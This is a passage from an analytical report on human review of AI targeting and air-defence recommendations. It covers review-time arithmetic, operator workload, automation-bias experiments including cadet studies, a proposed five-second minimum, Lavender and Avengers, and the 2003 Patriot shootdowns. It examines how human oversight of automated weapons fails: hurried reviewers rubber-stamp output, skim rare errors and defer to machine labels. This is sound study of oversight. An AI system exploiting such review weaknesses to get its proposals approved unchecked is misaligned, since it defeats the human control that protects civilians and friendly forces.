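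Rule-checking software can still help by making a fact check compulsory. An order might forbid any strike on a building without an image less than 30 days old and the name of an analyst who has examined it. A program can verify the date and the name, and it would have held up the strike on the school until somebody looked again. The House bill's clause requiring a second source not generated by AI alone could work the same way. But the program can only verify that the record is complete, and the record is the same whether the analyst looked at the image for two seconds or ten minutes.

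## How much time a review takes and how much there is

The time available limits how carefully anyone can look. At the port, the missile's speed and the radar's range determine how much time the officer has. An analyst's time for each proposal depends on how many proposals the software produces and how many colleagues share them.

### The seconds a defender has

The time left for a person to judge an approaching object is

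T = (R₁ − R₂) ÷ v − t

R₁ is the distance at which the radar first sees the object, and R₂ is the distance by which the battery must engage it. v is the closing speed, and t is the time detection and identification take.

The figures in this example are invented. A radar first detects an object 40 km away, closing at 300 m/s, and the battery must engage it before it comes within 10 km. The object covers those 30 km in 100 seconds. If detection and identification take 60 seconds, the officer has 40 seconds for the review. If the interceptor must reach the object, not just launch, by the 10 km mark, it needs ten of those seconds to fly there at 1,000 m/s, which leaves the officer 30.

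The officer's share of the time shrinks faster than the total because the software uses the first 60 seconds. At 400 m/s the total falls from 100 seconds to 75, but the officer's share falls from 40 seconds to 15, and at 500 m/s the officer has no time left.

In 40 seconds, the officer could just about do every check, as long as someone at the airport answers the phone. Reading the label and the speed might take five seconds, comparing the track with the civil air corridor another five, asking the crew of a second radar ten, and phoning the airport 15, for a total of 35 seconds. With only 15 seconds, most officers would probably do the quick checks and skip the phone call. But the quick checks reuse the battery's own track, so they are the least likely to reveal that the track is wrong.

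### The hours a target list takes

As a second illustration, suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and analysts need 20 minutes to review each one properly. The whole list would take about 333 person-hours. To finish in three days, an army would need 4.6 analysts working round the clock, or 14 working eight hours a day. One analyst working nonstop for those three days would have about 4.3 minutes per target.

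Fourteen analysts are not many for a large army, so a long list doesn't by itself rule out careful review. But armies also buy this software to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about twenty people where the older cell needed more than 2,000 support staff. If all twenty did nothing but review, they would need almost 17 hours for the 1,000 proposals.

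War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by the thousand strikes often cited for the start of the recent war with Iran and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That is the average interval between strikes, not the length of a review. With 14 reviewers always on duty, each could spend 20 minutes on a target and the army could still strike every 86 seconds. The figure does apply if one commander personally approves every strike.

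Some questions are also hard to divide among more reviewers. War on the Rocks explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser judges whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser judges whether it would be wise. It gives the example of an enemy commander whom an army could lawfully bomb, but who is in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire. Very few people will know about the talks, whereas any trained analyst can compare a photograph with a map. Hiring more analysts would therefore speed up most of the review, but strikes would still have to wait for the policy adviser.

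The same article suggests using AI to help with the review, for example by finding precedents, flagging allies' concerns and arguing against each proposal. It concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. Such a system would be most useful if it had evidence that the targeting software lacked, because otherwise it might only repeat the software's mistake in better-written form.

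### One person supervising many weapons

The Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that an operator can send to a new target while the missile is in flight. Cummings describes a two-screen simulator for this job. One screen shows all the missiles and targets on a map. The operator monitors the missiles and redirects them when the battle changes.

In a two-screen missile simulation, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 highly autonomous missiles. They had to redirect missiles to urgent targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three objective measures and on situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they go from handling 10 or 11 aircraft to 17. The missile experiment also suggested that, as a rule of thumb, performance drops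 markedly once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time.

It may seem odd that people fail while they still have 30% of their time free. The reason is probably that requests don't arrive at even intervals. Suppose they arrive at random, vary in length and take 20 seconds on average. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait before the operator turns to a request is

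W = 20 s × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the operator is busy. The wait is 20 seconds when u is 50%, about 47 seconds at 70% and 180 seconds at 90%. An air-defence officer with 40 seconds for each proposal would therefore already be in trouble at 70%, because the average proposal would expire before the officer looked at it.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that predictions of how many drones one person can control must include such waits, because the waits can lead to a system failure. The missile experiment supports a limit between 12 and 16 missiles for that task, but the limit would be different for another weapon. The sailors' job was to redirect missiles, so the experiment did not measure how many wrongly labelled targets they would have caught. Catching those takes longer than choosing which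 missile to send, so the limit for a real review is probably lower.

### Accuracy against the clock

Most of the detailed experiments on deadlines use civilian tasks. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens by working through sets of rules. An AI system recommended a medicine, sometimes wrongly, and explained its choice. Some participants saw the recommendation before deciding, some saw it afterwards, some got no help and the rest got a mixture.

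In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without time pressure. Those under pressure relied too heavily on the AI when its advice came first, and they answered faster. This pattern did not appear without time pressure. The finding is a concern for the battery because its officer always sees "hostile, 90%" before forming an opinion.

The smaller experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After people had worked with the timer, their behaviour changed little when it was removed. If soldiers react the same way, crews who train for speed may keep hurrying when they have plenty of time. The evidence for this is weak because the task lasted only twenty minutes and involved cartoon aliens, but it would be easy to test in a simulator.

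*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used a task closer to target review. Its 129 participants saw pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether both showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

On average the advice raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. It helped most when time was shortest, so final accuracy was similar across time limits, at 77.6% after two seconds of viewing and 79.8% after ten. This is a good reason to give hurried people a machine's advice, but the system would have been more accurate alone, and people corrected few of its errors. On the pairs it got wrong, seeing its answer reduced people's accuracy by a relative 44% with two seconds of viewing, 45% with five and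 31% with ten.

The differences between those three falls were not statistically significant. Each person saw only two system errors per time limit, too few to show whether time pressure makes people accept more of them. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no sign that people relied more on an automated aid under time pressure. The aid was right only 85% of the time, and people were more accurate without it, so they had good reason to be wary. Earlier experiments that found an effect used much tighter deadlines and more reliable aids.

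The evidence that people search less under time pressure is more consistent. In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, people played two economic games in which they could look up information before each decision. When the average decision time fell from about 2.2 seconds to 1.1, the average number of look-ups fell from 2.17 to 1.39 in one game and from 2.21 to 1.66 in the other. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an automated aid searched medical X-rays less when time was short.

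Looking for evidence against a machine's label for a target is a form of search, and a hurried officer is likely to do less of it for the same reasons these participants searched less. However, the participants weren't deciding whether to kill anyone, and none of their tasks required them to find such evidence.

### A minimum of five seconds

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for human decision-making between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The rule would not apply to time-critical defences, such as systems that protect tanks from rockets within milliseconds and guns that shoot down artillery shells.

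According to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, studies show that drivers taking over from automated cars need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of the situation. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less.

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. The participants then placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Their errors in placing the cars levelled off when scenes lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their errors about speed were still falling at 20 seconds, the longest time tested. An air-defence officer also needs to know both where an object is and how it is moving, although the officer's screen displays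 its speed as a number.

Other driving studies had similar results. In one simulator experiment, drivers who had four seconds' notice before taking the wheel looked at 29% of the hidden hazards, and those with six seconds looked at 47%. Lu and colleagues cite another in which drivers needed at least eight seconds to notice a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along. An officer who is already watching the screen may be quicker than a driver who was playing a game on a tablet, but the officer also has to decide whether the computer is wrong about what is there, which the drivers did not have to do.

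ARI bases its upper limit on combat research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification much less effective. Bryant (2012), in *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking*, notes that systems that show soldiers where friendly troops are become less useful when their data lag. But an officer who thinks for ten seconds in front of a live display still sees current data. The finding is a good reason to keep displays current, but it doesn't show that ten seconds is too long for a review.

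So five seconds is enough time to react but hardly enough to check anything. An officer who has just had a call from the airport about a business jet can stop the shot, but an officer who has no doubts yet is unlikely to find a reason for them in that time. In ARI's own story, a naval officer has time to read a confidence score of 94%, but not to ask whether an intercepted radio signal really came from the boat in the picture, and five seconds would not be enough to find out. ARI also says that the operator of the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds, and admits that a five-second rule might not have prevented the accident.

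ARI says that the five-second minimum is a precondition for judgement, that armies must also provide training and better displays, and that commanders can always require more time. This is a fair defence of a legal minimum, but the number could still do harm if it became a target. A contractor might design a screen for five-second decisions because that was the legal minimum, and an officer who took 30 seconds might have to explain why.

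The rule would also need to cover cases where nobody responds. ARI intends it to make human approval the normal arrangement. But unless the law required consent, a weapon could arguably comply by waiting five seconds after its recommendation and then firing if nobody objected.

### The objection from missile defence

Any required delay gives an attacker time. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, argues that requiring a person to approve each interception during a mass drone attack can lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. Ukraine has built its Octopus interceptor drones to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without approval for each one.

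The strength of this objection depends on whether the delays run one after another or all at once. Suppose 40 drones approach at 50 m/s. If one person approves them in turn and spends five seconds on each, the drones fly 10 km in the 200 seconds before the last approval. If all 40 delays run at once, the drones fly only 250 m. The objection is therefore strong against individual approval but fairly weak against a single five-second pause. However, the pause is short largely because it leaves no time for review, since the operator has only an eighth of a second for each drone.

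ARI's exceptions would answer the objection for most short-range defences, since an artillery shell is hard to mistake for an airliner. They work less well for a battery like the one at the port, because an exemption for incoming missiles would make the officer's five seconds depend on the software's label. If the software mislabelled a civil aircraft as a cruise missile, the officer would not get the delay that should help catch the error. A safer exemption would depend on facts that are harder to get wrong, such as whether the object is small, very fast and already within a few kilometres.

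With those defences exempt, the rule would mainly cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft where no incoming weapon sets the deadline. In many of these cases the attacker could wait much longer than five seconds. A minimum review time of several minutes for a building, with a waiver for targets about to move, would be more likely to produce a real check.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

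An anonymous Israeli source who used Lavender, software that marked Palestinian men in Gaza as suspected militants, told +972 and Local Call that he spent 20 seconds checking that a target was a man. He said he did dozens of these checks a day and added nothing but a stamp of approval.

The Israeli army rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. That requirement doesn't show how long the examinations took, because an army can order an independent examination and still give its analysts only 20 seconds for it.

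Kahn and colleagues raise a different doubt in a footnote. Citing reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. But commanders may have accepted a low confidence level for adding people to a list and also allowed very little time for the reviews that could remove them. The footnote gives no alternative figure for how long the reviews lasted.

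The 20-second figure should therefore count as testimony, disputed by other sources, about one stage of the process, not as a measured average for the army. Other officers may have spent longer on the same targets at a later stage. Time-stamped logs could settle most of this if they recorded when a reviewer opened and closed each file and what the reviewer looked at.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours, compared with 333 hours at 20 minutes each. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are wrong and 30 of those are women (the 30 is an invented figure). A reviewer who checks only the target's sex would remove those 30 and leave 70 wrong names among 970, reducing the error rate from 10% to about 7%. The check would still not distinguish a militant from a male neighbour who uses the same phone.

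### Ukraine's 12,000 detections a week

Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and, according to The Cipher Brief, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. It does not fire weapons, and people confirm the targets and decide which ones to use scarce ammunition on. Ukrainian officials describe the software as a filter for human judgement. The Cipher Brief asks at what point exhausted analysts start approving recommendations they can no longer evaluate.

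One person working without a break for a week would have 50 seconds for each of the 12,000 detections. Spending 20 minutes on each would take 4,000 hours, which is a week's work for 100 analysts at 40 hours each. A country at war could find 100 analysts if it gave the work priority. The real load may be lighter, since 12,000 is the most the software can identify and several cameras may report the same tank. Review seems to require a lot of labor, but these figures don't show that it is impossible.

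Staff are scarce, however. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian frontline units have 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and some as little as 30%. Cheap weapons also increase the number of targets to review. An army with few missiles reserves them for important targets and never needs to review the others. But an attack drone can cost as little as $400, so almost any vehicle the software finds is worth attacking, and somebody has to confirm each one.

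Many of these targets also move. A lorry travelling at 30 km/h covers 10 km during a 20-minute review, so the analyst may approve a position the lorry has already left. More analysts would shorten the queue but not the review. To shorten the review, an army would have to split the checks on one target among several people working at the same time, and a brigade at half strength may not have enough people.

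## Automation bias and its opposite in experiments

Extra analysts and longer deadlines prevent mistakes only if reviewers use the time to find the machine's errors. Several experiments, including two with trainee officers, have measured how people respond to wrong advice from a machine.

### What a reviewer adds

The number of wrong proposals that get past a reviewer is

wrong approvals = machine errors × P(accept | error)

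The last term is the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong proposal. If software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors accepts 10 wrong targets, and one who catches 30% accepts 35.

Algorithm aversion can also lead a reviewer to refuse some of the 950 correct proposals. If the stricter reviewer refuses 20% of them (190) and the more lenient one refuses 2% (19), choosing the stricter reviewer prevents 25 wrong strikes but blocks 171 more correct ones, about seven for each mistake prevented. Many commanders would accept that for a list of buildings, since an analyst can order a new photograph of a doubtful building and reconsider it the next day, but at the port a wrong refusal lets a missile through.

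A catch rate means little unless the number of refusals is also reported. If 50 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, a reviewer who refused 800 at random would catch 80% of the errors on average. But 10 of the remaining 200 proposals would be wrong, the same 5% as before the review. A useful reviewer refuses wrong proposals more often than correct ones, so an experiment has to measure both refusal rates.

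### Errors of omission and commission in the laboratory

In the best-known early experiments, from the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people fly a simulated aircraft and watch its instruments. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that also monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. People with the computer missed more of the events it failed to report than people without it did. They also followed some of its recommendations that contradicted instruments that were always right.

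Mosier and Skitka attributed automation bias to people using the machine's output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). That is, people use the output as a shortcut instead of carefully gathering and assessing information themselves.

A second look at each proposal can correct errors of commission but not errors of omission. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 68 of 1,000 tracks and missed one of the 20 hostile ones. To find it, someone would have to review the 932 tracks the software did not flag, which is most of the work the software was supposed to save.

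Knowing a system well doesn't always prevent such lapses. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, who was president of Tesla when he tried its Autopilot in 2016. McNeill wrote that he was so comfortable that he kept driving past his exits while busy with emails and calls, though he knew this was "not a recommended use".

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

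A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A likely reason is that checking an accurate machine seldom turns up an error. If 5% of proposals are wrong and a proper review takes 20 minutes, a reviewer who catches every error finds one about every seven hours. If 0.1% are wrong, the same reviewer finds one about every 333 hours. Most people would begin to skim long before then, and skimming would seem justified, since a batch of 100 proposals would contain no error about nine times out of ten.

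Skimming can use up much of the gain from better software. Suppose developers cut the errors from 50 in 1,000 to 10, and the reviewer, who used to accept 20% of the errors, now accepts 80%. Wrong approvals fall from 10 to 8. The machine is five times as accurate, but the number of mistaken strikes drops by only a fifth. (The review reports that bias increases, not by how much, so the 80% is invented.)

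The better machine is still worth having, because a reviewer who trusts it also rejects fewer correct proposals. But there would be eight wrong strikes, rather than the two a commander would expect if they assumed the reviewer would still catch 80% of the errors.

An organisation can also come to believe that a system makes no errors. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches because faulty accounting software showed money missing. According to Kahn and colleagues in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the system's users found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were thieves than that the software was faulty, despite substantial evidence to the contrary.

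### Ten aircraft in nine countries

Earlier experiments mostly used small American samples, and few involved a military task. Horowitz and Kahn therefore surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then identified ten more, five easier ones followed by five harder ones. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The advice was right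 or wrong at random, and one round in nine had no advice.

The advice was therefore wrong about half the time, whatever the description said, which is no better than chance on a choice between two answers. Frequent errors give the experimenters many cases to count, but they make the AI very different from a system that is right 95% of the time. If Lyell and Coiera are right, people would probably accept a larger share of a more accurate system's errors.

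On average, participants switched 23% of the time. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. Skill mattered more, as people who got all five practice aircraft wrong switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in what people already knew about AI. They combined a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. In their statistical model, the chance of switching answers after AI advice is 20% for people with the least background, rises to 25% as background increases, then falls to 16% for people with the most. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, people with no background distrust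 the AI, those with a little trust it too much, and those with a lot know when to question it.

The data support the rise better than the fall. The 16% appears to be the model's value for an index of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86, where the same equation gives about 19%. The model's curve peaks at an index of about 0.42, and three-quarters of the participants scored below 0.31. In the raw averages, the peak comes earlier, near the middle of the sample. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

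Switching is also not always automation bias, since a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. An appendix gives a more direct measure, the share of switches that corrected a mistake. Among people who had done poorly in practice, this share rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%. This is the experiment's best evidence that knowledge of AI helps, although people who know more about AI may just have been paying more attention.

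### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after advice, in the descriptive tables | 23% | 14% |
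| Switched after advice, in the comparison of the groups | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of the easier rounds where it was wrong (model) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets switched more often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing (4.6%). The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group treated the AI and the human analyst significantly differently.

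Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Responding this way makes sense with real equipment, since a tested system is usually more reliable. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other adviser, so the description was no help in deciding whether to believe it.

The two sets of switching rates differ by a factor of about two, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why. The lower rates might count only switches to wrong advice, which would roughly account for the difference, but this is a guess. In both sets, the cadets switched roughly 40% less often than the public.

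The two sets of rates for wrong advice are easier to reconcile. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the counts are too large for that. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and 45% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 rounds, close to the published total of 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives 519, and the published total is 516. So the 9.0% and 3.9% are almost certainly shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right and following it could not cause an error. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates, to about the 18.2% and 8.3% in the statistical model.

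The 8.3% figure understates how often cadets end up agreeing with a wrong AI, because it leaves out those who had already made the same mistake before the advice arrived and saw no reason to switch. If the practice scores are any guide, that happened in about 23% of the rounds with wrong advice. Adding the two gives about 31% for the cadets, and the same method gives 66% for the public. At those rates, the cadets would approve about 16 of 50 wrong proposals, rather than the four implied by 8.3% alone, and the public would approve 33.

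The figures for algorithm aversion have a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that cadets were as averse as the public. But the 45.1% and 44.4% seem to include everyone who had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed, which is not aversion. Because 77% of cadets were right from the start, correct advice contradicted their first answer only about 23% of the time, compared with 48% for the public. The two groups could therefore have quite different attitudes despite the nearly equal percentages. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

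### Whether training explains the difference

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's military and AI education probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The difference could also have several other explanations.

The most obvious difference is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% during practice, about what guessing would produce, even with feedback and unlimited time. People who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice, and it seems harsh to call that bias when they have just read in the survey that the adviser was extensively tested.

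The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, and the cadets still do better. But five practice rounds are too few to measure skill well. Someone who is right 77% of the time will get three or fewer out of five about a third of the time, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the difference in skill.

The same model offers little support for AI education as the cause, because AI background had no detectable effect on following wrong advice. The cadets' average index was 0.41, which would also put them near the peak of the 2022 curve, where reliance on the AI is highest. (The later index weights its parts differently, so the comparison is rough.)

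The samples were also surveyed three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become part of student life. Kahn and colleagues reasonably argue that this matters little for spotting wing shapes, but it could well affect how people react to advice from an AI. The cadets were also Americans who had passed a demanding selection, and 45% of those invited volunteered, for a small amount of course credit. They may have been more careful than the nine-country survey panel even before their education at West Point.

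The experiment also does not show how well participants would do with less time. They had 10 seconds for each easier aircraft and 7 for each harder one, but the harder aircraft also had one feature completely hidden and always came last. Any difference in results between the two sets could come from the time limit, the hidden feature or tiredness. The bias rates cover only the easier aircraft, because nobody could verify the answer on the harder ones.

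The cadets followed wrong advice in only 20 rounds, and the model's 95% interval for their 8.3% rate is 4.4% to 12.1%. The difference between the cadets and the public is probably real, but its cause is unknown. A better experiment would give the AI course to a random half of a class, then test the whole class on the same day. It would also include targets that the AI fails to flag, since this experiment could not measure errors of omission.

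### When people can see the target

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested a second group of trainee officers in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Australian cadets each watched 12 short videos, acting as gunners protecting troops on reconnaissance, and had to decide whether to shoot. The videos showed a person with either a rifle or a camera, or with either a gun or a phone. Some videos had a text label like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

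The labels had no significant effect. With clear videos, 54 cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with a correct label, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with a wrong one. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need labels, so they darkened and blurred the videos for another 27 cadets. This group did best with wrong labels, probably by chance.

The cadets might have benefited from help with one of the objects, an oddly shaped camera. In the researchers' model for the clear videos, the chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing was 94% if the person held a rifle and 32% if they held the camera. Replacing a wrong label with a correct one did not change this. The cadets also remained very confident when they were wrong, so they may have seen little reason to read the labels.

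These groups were too small to rule out an effect. For the clear videos with a gun or a phone, the model's estimated rate of bad decisions was about 8% with a wrong label and 3.5% with a correct one. That would be a large benefit in combat, but the difference could have been due to chance.

People who are less certain seem easier to sway. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to distinguish enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty, with advice from a robot. They reversed their judgements when the robot randomly disagreed with them. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and participants trusted the most human-like version only modestly more than the least human-like one.

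Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit their conclusion to straightforward situations in which people trust their own eyes. The officer at the port cannot see the object and judges it from the same track that the software has labelled. Such an officer has more reason to follow the machine than the Australian cadets did, so the study's result is little reassurance about air defence.

### Remedies

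In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards so that users understand what a system can and cannot do. Their evidence comes from car accidents and driver research, not from trials of military training. Drivers who learn about driver-assistance systems only by using them can misunderstand them after a few trips. In at least one study, people who began with a more capable system carried their trust over to others that might be less capable. Analysts who switch recognition models could do the same, so a qualification should probably apply to one version of the software and expire when developers change it.

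Warnings cost less than training, but there is less reason to expect them to help much. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to make the alerts in its steering software more prominent and to suspend the feature for drivers who kept ignoring them. The update came with an optional text summary and no training. The American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later, and it was unclear at the time whether the changes had worked.

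Another remedy is to have people judge before they see the machine's answer. Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with fictional alien patients supports this, since people under time pressure relied too heavily on advice that came first. But participants in the aircraft experiments always answered before they saw the advice, and many still switched to wrong answers.

Having analysts judge first might help more if a disagreement led to a closer review instead of an immediate decision. Suppose an analyst briefly examines each of 1,000 proposed targets without seeing the software's reasons, and judges 80% of them correctly, whether or not the software is right. The analyst will object to 40 of the 50 wrong proposals and 190 of the 950 correct ones. The software is right in 83% of these disagreements, so an analyst who always defers to it will usually be right but catch no errors, while one who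 always insists will reject 190 correct proposals. If a colleague instead gave each of the 230 disputed proposals a full 20-minute review, the work would take 77 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole list, and would cover 40 of the 50 wrong proposals.

The first look also takes time, and it will catch fewer errors if the analyst works from the same old photograph as the software. The port battery could hide its label for the first ten seconds, but it would not have time for a second review.

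A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as Kahn and colleagues report in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that the best designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The explanation "Hostile because of its speed and course" only repeats what is already on the screen. "No reply to the coded signal, and no second radar has detected it" gives the officer two things to check, much as a display of the data's sources and ages would.

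Planting known errors in exercises can test a crew and might also train it. None of these experiments tried this directly, and the aircraft experiments gave people no advice during practice, so they couldn't learn from practice how often the adviser was wrong. Lyell and Coiera's finding indirectly supports the idea, because planted errors make a reliable machine look less consistent. If an army adds 20 wrong proposals to a list of 1,000 that contains one real error, an attentive analyst will find an error about every 50 proposals.

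Planted errors would also let commanders estimate the chance that a reviewer accepts an error, which is the number missing from the formula at the start. If a crew catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its catch rate is about 80%, give or take 11 percentage points. If one proposal in 1,000 contained a real error, the army would have to wait for about 50,000 proposals to collect 50 real errors, and it might never discover some of the ones the crew missed.

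Planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as a building whose use has changed since it was last photographed. A crew that practises on obvious errors, such as tennis courts labelled as barracks, will get good at catching those rather than realistic ones. Examiners should also keep planted errors off live target lists, where a missed one could lead to a real strike.

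## Air defence: the Patriot shootdowns and Iran Air 655

Air-defence crews have made mistakes similar to those in the aircraft-recognition experiments, but with live missiles. Official investigators examined three of these accidents. Two happened in 2003 and involved Patriot, a US Army system that fires interceptors from the ground at missiles and aircraft. The third happened in 1988 and involved Aegis, which does much the same job on US Navy ships.

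### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a British Tornado with a crew of two was returning to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet (5,500 m). A Patriot crew on the ground was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was heading straight for them, according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

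Patriot's computer wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The inquiry board listed many contributory factors, but none was an error in the aircraft's measured position or speed. The computer classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including whether they answered a coded identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, which made them broad enough to fit a Tornado descending towards its runway. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

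The battery sent the coded signal and got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit did not necessarily display such failures. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The board counted the missing code as a contributory factor, although a transponder with no power would not have answered either code.

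The crew had little else to check. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. According to the board, they had about one minute to decide, although Americans for Responsible Innovation gives less than ten seconds for the same accident. One minute is three times as long as the officer at the port has, but extra time is of limited use to a crew without another source of evidence. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

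The shot complied with the rules of engagement, which allowed the battery to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Software that compared the planned shot with the rules would therefore have approved it. Waiting was probably the best check, since the board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had practised on generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's own weapons or to recognising false alarms.

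### The F/A-18

A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during the campaign, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed both shootdowns and reported that Patriot had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile.

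The board's full report is secret, and its public summary doesn't explain what the radar showed, why a fighter matched the criteria for a ballistic missile, what the crew could check or how long they had. The public evidence therefore shows that the fighter was mislabelled, but not why the crew acted on the label.

According to the summary, Patriot crews worked with an encrypted identification signal that performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Patriot, the Navy's ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not reliably share their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this design would be needed in a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights.

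The two shootdowns amounted to about one in 20,000 of the 41,000 flights, but two of the eleven targets in the board's account, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The other nine were real missiles. A crew that trusted every label would therefore have been wrong nearly one time in five. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, friendly aircraft would have been about 0.2% of the targets, and the same crew would have been right almost every time.

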